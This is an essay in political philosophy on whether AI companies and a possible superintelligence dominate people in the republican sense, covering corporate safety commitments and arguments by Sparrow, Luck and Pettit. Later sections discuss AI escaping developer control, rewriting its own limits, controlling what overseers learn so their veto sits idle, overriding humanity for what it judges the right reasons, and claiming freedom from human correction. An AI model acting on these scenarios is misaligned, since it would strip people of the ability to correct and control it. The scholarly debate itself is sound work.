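Much of the republican writing on digital domination concerns online platforms. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted advertisements might spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit an algorithm he cannot hold to account. The stakes in this example are small, but Hamilton also argues that the same companies can influence elections, and that they work across borders and change their products faster than states can regulate them.

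Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, examines the AI systems used by hospitals, banks, courts and public offices. People need these institutions to exercise their basic liberties. If a system denies a woman the treatment she needs, she may be unable to work, and she may never learn the reason for the denial because nobody can trace how the system reached its result. Maas doubts that better explanations would be enough, since a dictator who explained when and why he would interfere would still be a dictator. Asking patients to help design the system would not be enough either if its developers could ignore them, so their participation needs "teeth", meaning laws that force developers to act on it.

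Maas concludes that everyone in a modern digital society is dominated, which seems too strong. European data protection law, for example, lets people demand that a human review many fully automated decisions, so some of those affected have a check, though how well it works varies. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, even argue that automated rule could reduce domination. They reason that an algorithm has no will of its own and does not refuse a loan because it is hungry or in a bad mood. But they say citizens must be able to challenge a bank's decisions, because otherwise the algorithm may just carry out the will of its creators.

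That condition shows where to look for the master. Suppose a system rejects a woman's claim for benefits. The agency that uses it can reverse the decision, so the agency has power over her. The company that built it probably doesn't know she exists, so by Pettit's rule about knowledge it does not yet dominate her. The company can, however, change the model for every claimant at once, or cut the agency off. *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a Delft dissertation, traces developers' domination of the people affected by their systems to who makes the decisions, to the technical limits of AI, and to social structures that favour developers. (Whether a system could itself be a master depends on whether it could have a will, which is a question about more advanced AI.)

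*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes how people, states and companies can control AI. States can ban it, restrict its export, nationalise it or switch it off. Companies own it and can limit what it does. Ordinary people can refuse to use it, steer it with their instructions, or organise against it at work, but most of these tactics have little effect unless many people use them.

States and companies can also check each other. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Stead and Hobbs call the resulting dispute a warning. The refusal may have protected Americans from their government, but it depended on the company's own policy, which Americans do not control.

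A single company has limited power over an ordinary customer, because a customer it turns away can try another, like Pettit's worker who changes employers. There is less choice further down the supply chain, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs. Hadshar tells an explicitly fictional story about a company whose systems advise both the government and the voters. When the president tries to block the company's merger, the government's models predict economic collapse, and people's personal AI advisers agree. That would be interference on Pettit's definition, because it misrepresents people's options, and it would affect their liberty to speak and organise on an informed basis.

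### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

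GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives the company's reasons. The danger depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that paused alone would fall behind, lose some influence over safety, and perhaps let less careful companies take the lead. The old policy also made Anthropic reluctant to admit that a model had become dangerous, because the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

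These are good reasons to doubt that the pledge would have worked. The company made the promise, judged whether its conditions applied, and would have been worse off for applying them honestly. But the argument about competitors was available in 2023 too, and some people had taken the pledge seriously. In the comments on Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalls Anthropic staff telling him to hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* whether the company broke promises that others had relied on. Karnofsky, who led work on the new version and had not worked at Anthropic when it made the original pledge, thinks goals to aim for are better than specific commitments.

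Anthropic (2026) called its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced a change to the policy, and has kept revising it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay "very substantial" for companies that are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic's policy no longer required it to hold back. A liberal can reasonably give it credit for this, and a company that cares about danger is much better than one that does not. But Anthropic alone decided how long to wait, and it could have decided not to wait at all.

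### A trust and a foundation

Anthropic has also tried to limit the power of whoever runs it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and holds a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the aim is to balance stockholders' interests against the public's when decisions have consequences far beyond the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei directly but can replace directors, who presumably could.

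Another special share gives seven of the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven decide how to cast those votes, so four people can outvote all the public shareholders combined on those matters.

The Trust did not always use all its power. In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the four board seats the Trust could fill was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trustees and three chosen by stockholders, with Amodei able to break a tie. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs them was not public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the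 trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" against them, and that the required majority would grow over time. A passage quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* lists only the company and certain groups of large stockholders as able to enforce the agreement.

Independent trustees who control a majority of the board might force Anthropic to track the public's interests, which would make its power non-arbitrary by Pettit's 1997 definition. But the public cannot choose, remove or sue the trustees, so by his stricter 2012 definition even excellent trustees would not make that power any less arbitrary.

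OpenAI's equivalent is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which gained the power to appoint and remove the company's directors when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, both elected, set conditions before they allowed the change, so officials outside the company can hold it to those conditions.

OpenAI's history gives a reason to doubt such structures. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had complete legal power, but it could not run the company without its staff. The staff defeated this formal check with the leverage that Hadshar expects AI to remove. If AI systems did most of the research, the staff could no longer overrule a board, but they also could not stop a reckless chief executive.

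### Evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators can notice problems that a company would rather not publish. But unless a contract or law provides otherwise, the company chooses the evaluators, decides what they may see and can dismiss them. Brazil's audits of local governments are a stronger check, because mayors do not choose their auditors.

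On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, the one-page accord creates no enforceable federal requirements. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

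*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the government's side. The group, the Super Intelligence Force, has told the companies to report incidents. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed at a 3 December meeting to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by that date.

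Each company will hire its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts. Since 2002, though, American law has provided for a public board to inspect financial auditors and prison for executives who knowingly certify false accounts. The accord has no comparable board or penalty, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force.

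A voluntary promise can have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests that such commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Someone harmed by an AI system might therefore cite the accord in a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, as it has when companies broke their own privacy policies. Its chairman now helps lead the group that works with the signatories, which may make the agency less likely to sue.

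### Companies that ask for laws

The companies admit that their promises are not enough. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous AI systems. In November he called for a power to halt the development of any model that has become too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their newest models to train later ones. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that there should be "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

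Amodei's position resembles that of Mill, who could not give up a husband's powers unless Parliament changed the law. A republican should welcome a company's request for an outside check, since it goes further than a promise to be good. The comparison is imperfect because Mill had nothing to gain from a new marriage law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic also published its own legislative proposal on testing, and Amodei wrote that the company intended to give it substantial financial backing. The accusation doesn't show that the rules would be bad, but it is a reason for legislators not to let one company write them.

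The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, objects to the idea that good people must win the race. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), he argues that neither the government, nor a few careful companies, nor a well-behaved AI should have a monopoly on intelligence. He writes that the United States did well because of checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints. He accepts that the dangers are real but notes that governments have long used real threats to take away people's freedom. Hadshar also worries that more government control over AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power.

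### Checks from outside

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in yearly sales could owe $1.5 billion. The company can appeal to the EU's courts, but it has no power to repeal the Act. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the Commission, and a panel of scientists can alert it to dangers, but the Commission decides whether to act. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission has less control over a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California.

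A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company may change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the state can enforce a commitment only while the company chooses to keep it in the framework.

The federal government may weaken such laws. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a new Justice Department group has absorbed an earlier one that the department set up to challenge state AI laws in court. The new group will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Congress could move the other way. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the November elections have made safety legislation more likely.

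The four questions asked of Parliament's promise to the colonists give these results:

| | Who can revoke it? | Who can enforce it? | Can the people affected set enforcement in motion? | What does breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic | California's attorney general, while the policy stands | Only by complaining to the state | A fine that is small for the company, and lost trust |
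| Anthropic's Trust (terms described in 2023) | A large majority of stockholders | The company and some large stockholders | No | A lawsuit |
| OpenAI's foundation | OpenAI, within the attorneys general's conditions | Two attorneys general | Only by complaining to the states | A lawsuit by a state |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Nobody, without a contract or a law | No | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | Any company that signed | Nobody directly | No | Embarrassment and the president's displeasure |
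| EU's AI Act | EU legislators | The European Commission | Businesses that use the model can complain | A large fine or loss of the European market |

Only the AI Act does well in the first column. Even so, it gives Europeans only indirect control, and the models also affect people in Kenya or Brazil, who have no vote in the EU.

### Is it domination?

In the United States, each AI company still largely decides for itself what to train, how quickly, and what to do with a model it keeps for its own use. It also writes the published limits on its conduct and chooses its own auditors.

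These powers are mostly unchecked, but that doesn't make them domination. Most of the promises concern accidents, such as a model that escapes its developers' control. A company that exposes the public to such an accident wrongs people, perhaps very seriously, but it does not deliberately interfere in their choices, and Pettit counts only interference that is more or less intentional. Because most of the promises concern accidents, a company could also keep every promise in the table and still have the power to manipulate its customers. The pause pledge would have made Anthropic safer without making it more answerable to the people who use its models.

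Pettit distinguishes what someone can do from what is merely possible. An agency that rejects claims by algorithm and hears no appeals can already interfere with a claimant, so it dominates her. An employer or a bank may do the same, usually with the AI company only indirectly involved. The small group in Hadshar's argument, which could rule without anyone's cooperation, does not yet exist. Such a group may emerge, so on the present evidence most people face a risk of domination by AI companies rather than domination itself. It may be hard to tell when a group has gained this power, because that depends on how much of a company's or a government's work AI systems can do, which outsiders often cannot observe.

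The risk is still unusual because the loss of power could be hard to reverse. Slaves could hope for abolition and the colonists could fight, but Hadshar argues that people whose work and force no longer mattered would have little means of recovering their position. A dictator's death might not help them either, because AI systems could go on applying his values. If Hadshar is even partly right, people should demand enforceable limits while the companies still need their work. In 2023, staff used their leverage to bring Altman back as chief executive. Staff with the same leverage could insist on evaluators whom the company cannot dismiss, but only while it cannot replace its staff.

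## A friendly superintelligence as master

The small group in Hadshar's argument would rule through AI systems that obeyed it. A capable enough system might stop obeying anyone, and then the AI itself would hold the power.

People have worried about this for a long time. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article, Brad Darrach (1970) described a wheeled robot in California that could find a ramp, push it against a platform and roll up. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, told him that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, and that its powers would be "incalculable" soon afterwards. Minsky said that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive "at their sufferance", and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

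Minsky was wrong about the date, but people still cite his reasons for worrying. Engineers could program a computer to test its decisions for their value to human beings, but Darrach points out that an autonomous computer could, without any malice, write a program that cancelled those instructions. Minsky also thought unplugging a system that ran a country's economy would be no use, because it would be like cutting off the country's food supply.

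### Sparrow's argument

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the good luck Minsky hoped for would not be enough. Sparrow says he struggles to form an opinion on whether anyone will build a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, but he assumes it for the sake of argument. Many people who fear superintelligence hope to solve the "Friendly AI problem" by making sure that it goes on caring about us. Using Pettit's 1997 definition of domination, Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us because it could interfere in our choices whenever it liked, just as a dog with the run of the house still depends on its kind owner's permission.

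Humans would then be in the position of Hume's powerless creatures, and a superintelligence that agreed with Hume would think it owed us gentle treatment but not justice.

Sparrow considers whether a friendly AI could avoid being a master by interfering only when this was in our interests. He argues that a dictator who does this is still a dictator, and that people are free under a power only if they can resist it.

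The AI might also consult us. Sparrow takes this suggestion from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People would decide on their goals and the AI would find the best way to reach them, as an executive serves a legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he wants power to be "hostage to reason" in a strong sense. A government must give its citizens reasons they accept, and they must be able to stop it if they do not accept them. The ultimate check on a government, he writes, is its citizens' capacity to overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit its power. If so, it could consult us and still do as it liked.

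Finally, the AI's designers might guarantee that it never turned against us. If this means only that the AI will never want to harm us, Sparrow thinks we would still be at its mercy, because it could harm us if it did want to. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. If its design made it impossible for the AI ever to want to harm us, he accepts that our freedom might survive, but he sees three difficulties. A machine with such limits on its desires might not be an agent, and so might not be truly intelligent. We probably could not impose the limits on a superintelligence. If we did, we would also fix its idea of our interests, and that idea might be badly wrong. Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks research may lead to superintelligence should reconsider whether to do it at all.

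He suspects that researchers overlook the problem partly because they think of freedom as non-interference, a view that suits the rich people and companies who fund some of them. But the motives behind a view do not show that it is wrong, and the same is true of Skinner's history of liberalism. A liberal such as Carter can say that if the AI were reliably friendly, people would lose very little freedom.

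### Intelligence and the power to overthrow

Pettit also relies on resistance as a last resort, but the power to overthrow is too strict a test to apply to every relationship. A ward cannot overthrow her guardian, but a court can replace him if she complains. The Kiowas could not have overthrown the United States, but a court that enforced their treaty would still have given them some protection. The weaker party needs to be able to call on somebody who can stop the stronger one. If a superintelligence could defeat everyone, there would be nobody like that to call on.

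Another superintelligence might be able to check the first. Republicans have long wanted to divide a state's power among bodies that check one another, and power could be divided among several AIs in the same way. People would then resemble Simpson's slave with three masters, who is safe only while no two of them combine against him. Lovett and Pettit reply to Simpson that people have power together only if they know they can count on one another. This is less reassuring when applied to AIs, which might be much better than a crowd of strangers at finding out what the others would do.

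Sparrow's argument also depends on the inference that superior intelligence would give an AI power over people. A central banker usually understands money better than the legislators who gave her the job, but they can change her instructions or replace her. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that unelected bodies avoid domination, so far as they do, because those they act for can still monitor, contest and override them. When such a body does dominate, republicans can restrict its mandate or replace its officials. If the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, the paper argues, such reforms lose their purpose, or in its words, reform "loses its target". For Sparrow's argument to hold, a superintelligence would have to be able to defeat attempts to restrain it, not merely be cleverer than the people making them. Sparrow leaves to others the factual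 question of how large a gap that would take.

He also expects people to pander to the AI, as dogs please their owners to get food. This would make sense if they doubted its friendliness, but not if they knew that it would treat them well whatever they did. Sparrow takes the eyeball test to show mainly whether people feel dominated. That makes the test too easy for the AI to pass, because people who had grown up under a gentle superintelligence might feel no fear. Pettit's own version depends on whether people have reason to be afraid, not on how they feel.

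Pettit's theory can explain Minsky's worry about becoming pets, but Kolodny's, as it stands, cannot. A pet ranks below its owner, and Kolodny's theory is about this kind of inferiority. But he holds that only natural persons can subordinate one another, so on his theory a superintelligence could not make anyone its inferior. Part of his reason is that it makes no sense to rank a person against a collective body. That reason does not obviously apply to a single machine, so he could perhaps extend the theory.

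### Luck's comparison with God

Not everyone minds the prospect of being a pet. In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) quotes Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, as saying that we want to be "the family pet". Luck himself is more cautious, but doubts that domination by a friendly superintelligence would be so bad. He states Sparrow's argument roughly like this:

1. We should want to be free.
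2. Anyone who should want freedom should also want to avoid domination.
3. Anyone who should want to avoid domination should hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.
4. So we should hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.

Luck then puts God in the place of the superintelligence, assuming only that God has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI. God's goodness would not prevent domination, since Sparrow thinks a benevolent dictator still dominates. God might consult us before acting, but we could not remove him if we disagreed, nor could we look him in the eye as equals. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also want God not to exist. Someone who would be glad if God existed, whether or not they believe he does, has to reject one of the premises.

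This argument has no force against people who already dislike the idea of God. The writer Christopher Hitchens, who compared God to a dictator, would have accepted its conclusion. Someone could also welcome God and still object to building a new master when we could choose not to.

Luck's argument requires only that God could intervene, so his God may never do so. Such a God is like Kramer's giant in the hills. A superintelligence that ran the food supply would be more like a slave's master, because people would need its cooperation every day. Someone could therefore welcome a distant God and object to the AI. Pettit could not easily give this reply, because on his account the giant dominates too.

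Luck also answers Sparrow's doubt about whether a machine with limits on its desires would be an agent. Most readers could not form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. A perfectly good and rational God could not have immoral or irrational desires, yet believers usually still consider God an agent. Even if Sparrow's doubt were justified, it would not help his case, because only an agent can dominate. If the limits turned the AI into a mere mechanism, it could not be our master, though its builders might be.

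Luck finds some support in Pettit. In *Republicanism*, Pettit wonders whether his recommendations are an unattainable wish-list, and whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he describes. Luck takes this to suggest that Pettit's intuitions may differ from Sparrow's, though he allows that the remark may be only rhetorical. Pettit's worry seems to be that people are too corruptible to keep a system of checks working. He could want incorruptible officials to run such a system without wanting an incorruptible ruler who is not subject to it.

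### Optimal freedom

Luck's main reply is that we should not want as much freedom as possible. He asks us to imagine that humanity, with the help of a friendly superintelligence, grows decadent and fearful, and decides to attack any alien civilization that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In one version, the AI cannot act against our interests, and humans destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against our interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI dominates us in it.

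He therefore changes the first premise to say that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing can dominate us for the right reasons. He calls this being "optimally free". The right kind of AI would leave us as much freedom as it could while keeping the power to step in when that was right, and it would count our loss of freedom as a harm each time it did. For example, it would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child a little too harshly.

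Luck compares this with ordinary family life. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive the children of adequate care and intimacy. She wants to minimize parents' domination of their children rather than eliminate it.

In this reply, Luck accepts the republican view that people under such an AI would be less free, and disputes only how much that matters. Sparrow partly agrees. He allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pet, as long as we recognize this as a threat and not a promise. One such circumstance might be a plague that would otherwise kill everyone.

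The disagreement affects how we should decide whether to build superintelligence. Luck compares the decision to boarding a plane. Most people fly despite a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for were a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds. Sparrow hopes to show that a friendly superintelligence is like the hijacking. If good enough results could make up for the loss of freedom, we have to consider the odds, including the odds that someone else will build an unfriendly superintelligence.

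Luck's example of the aliens is less damaging to republicans than it looks. The humans in it are about to dominate or kill others, which republicans already want to prevent. A law against attacking one's neighbours does not dominate the people it binds if they share control of it. The example therefore supports a check on humanity, but that check need not be a master. Luck could reply that all of humanity had become corrupt, so any check that humans controlled would have failed. In that case the aliens' survival depends on a power that no human can stop, and it would be hard to tell them that human freedom matters more than their lives.

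But in ordinary cases the phrase "for the right reasons" is a problem, because the AI would decide which reasons were right. Luck expects it to judge borderline cases far better than we do. Justice White trusted Congress in a similar way when he declined to consider the Kiowas' claim of fraud. The comparison with parents is also limited, because children grow up and courts can take them away from parents who burn them. Luck uses parents to show that domination is sometimes permissible, without claiming that humanity is like a child. Most people will grant that domination is sometimes permissible, but nobody has yet shown that it is permissible forever, over adults, without any court.

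Luck does not claim that building a friendly superintelligence would be good. He is not confident that it would be the right kind of agent, but he hopes he would not begrudge its existence if it were.

### An AI that cannot want to harm us

The hardest question is whether an AI that cannot want to harm us still has the power to interfere at will. This depends first on whether it is an agent. In his 2026 paper, Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. This definition doesn't require consciousness or unlimited desires. Even Shaky, which would look for the platform again if somebody moved it, nearly qualifies, and a superintelligence easily would. Pettit reassures us that the people have ready-made plans only for harmless purposes, but republicans could not say the same of a superintelligence,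 because it would make its own plans. Limited systems can dominate too. Pettit says that lifeguards would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

Some of Pettit's wording suggests that an AI that could never want to harm us would still dominate us. In his 2024 chapter, he says that someone has standby control over your choice if they have the power to hinder it "should they want to do so". Such an AI has the means to hinder our choices, and nothing would stop it if it wanted to. But it is doubtful that someone can do something just because they would do it if they wanted to. Lehrer (1968) describes a man who cannot bring himself to take a red sweet because of a pathological aversion. He would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one.

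According to Simpson, Pettit made a similar exception in 2008, when he wrote that a check inside a person's own mind can prevent domination if it disables them, as a phobia does. Conscience does not disable people, because they can act against it. His 2026 rule about knowledge also supports the exception, since someone who cannot choose to use a means of interfering is no more able to interfere than someone who does not know about it.

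So an AI's incapacity could end its domination, but an incapacity to *harm* is not enough. Republicans object to interference, and people often interfere out of kindness. Suppose a superintelligence runs the harbours and cannot will anything it regards as harmful. A woman wants to sail alone across the Atlantic. The AI works out that she has a 2 per cent chance of drowning and keeps the harbour gates closed. It believes it has protected her, but she can now sail only with its permission, and it could control everyone else's life in the same way.

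Republicans should ask instead for an AI that cannot act outside terms that people set and can change. It would have to be unable to deceive, manipulate or use force against them, since Pettit counts all of these as interference. It could still stop a murderer if the law required it to. The AI in Luck's second future fails this requirement because it overrules everyone, and many people will think that makes it better.

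The incapacity would also have to last. People sometimes overcome phobias by choosing to get treatment. An AI that could rewrite its own motives, as Darrach feared, could remove its own limits, just as Hobbes's sovereign could repeal any law that troubled him. If it could do this but did not want to, we would again depend on its goodwill. From outside, it might be hard to tell an AI that cannot change its motives from one that has not done so.

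### Who can correct it

An AI that people can correct is a different kind of master, or perhaps not a master at all. To correct an AI means to stop it or change its goals, even if it would rather continue. The power to stop it may be a weak check if people depend on it. If switching it off would cost each person a year's income, the AI could impose any lesser harm on them without giving them a reason to switch it off. The power to change its goals while it keeps working is a better check.

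People might hold such a power and never use it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) asks whether a human veto over an AI still matters if it stays idle. It compares the veto to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of someone who stands ready to force your choice but never needs to, which leaves you no less responsible for it. The paper answers that "what matters is whose work the idleness is". If people examined what the AI was doing and were content with it, they would still hold the veto. If the AI kept them content by controlling what they learned, the veto would be idle because of the AI, and they could no longer rely on it.

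Suppose instead that the veto works, but only five people hold passwords for changing the AI's goals, and any three passwords are enough. Three of these people acting together would then replace the AI as master, because it would do whatever they told it. They could interfere with anyone at will, as a slaveholder could through an obedient overseer. They would also need much less cooperation than Roman emperors did, whose own guards sometimes killed them. A company with sole power to correct a superintelligence would be in the same position, whatever it had promised.

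Luck's view looks stronger in this comparison, since a superintelligence with good values that nobody could correct would at least protect people from three corrupt password-holders. Republicans would rather check the password-holders. Citizens could choose and remove them, courts could hear complaints about them, and a separate body could suspend any change to the AI's goals until the public had seen it. Ordinary public offices already work in roughly this way, but officials who controlled a superintelligence could use it to win elections or get round the courts, so the checks would have to be in place before the AI became that powerful. Letting everyone change its goals on their own would not work, since any one person could then turn it against the rest.

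The AI may also have an objection to human control. *The Veto Variable* calls a veto that people may use at any time and for any reason "textbook arbitrary discretion" over the AI. If the AI were the kind of being whose freedom mattered, the argument against a superintelligence's power over us would also apply to our power over it. The paper sets this question aside. Sparrow also sees a profound tension between the AI's freedom and ours. Republicans normally resolve such conflicts with laws that bind both sides, and those laws work because the state that enforces them is stronger than either party.
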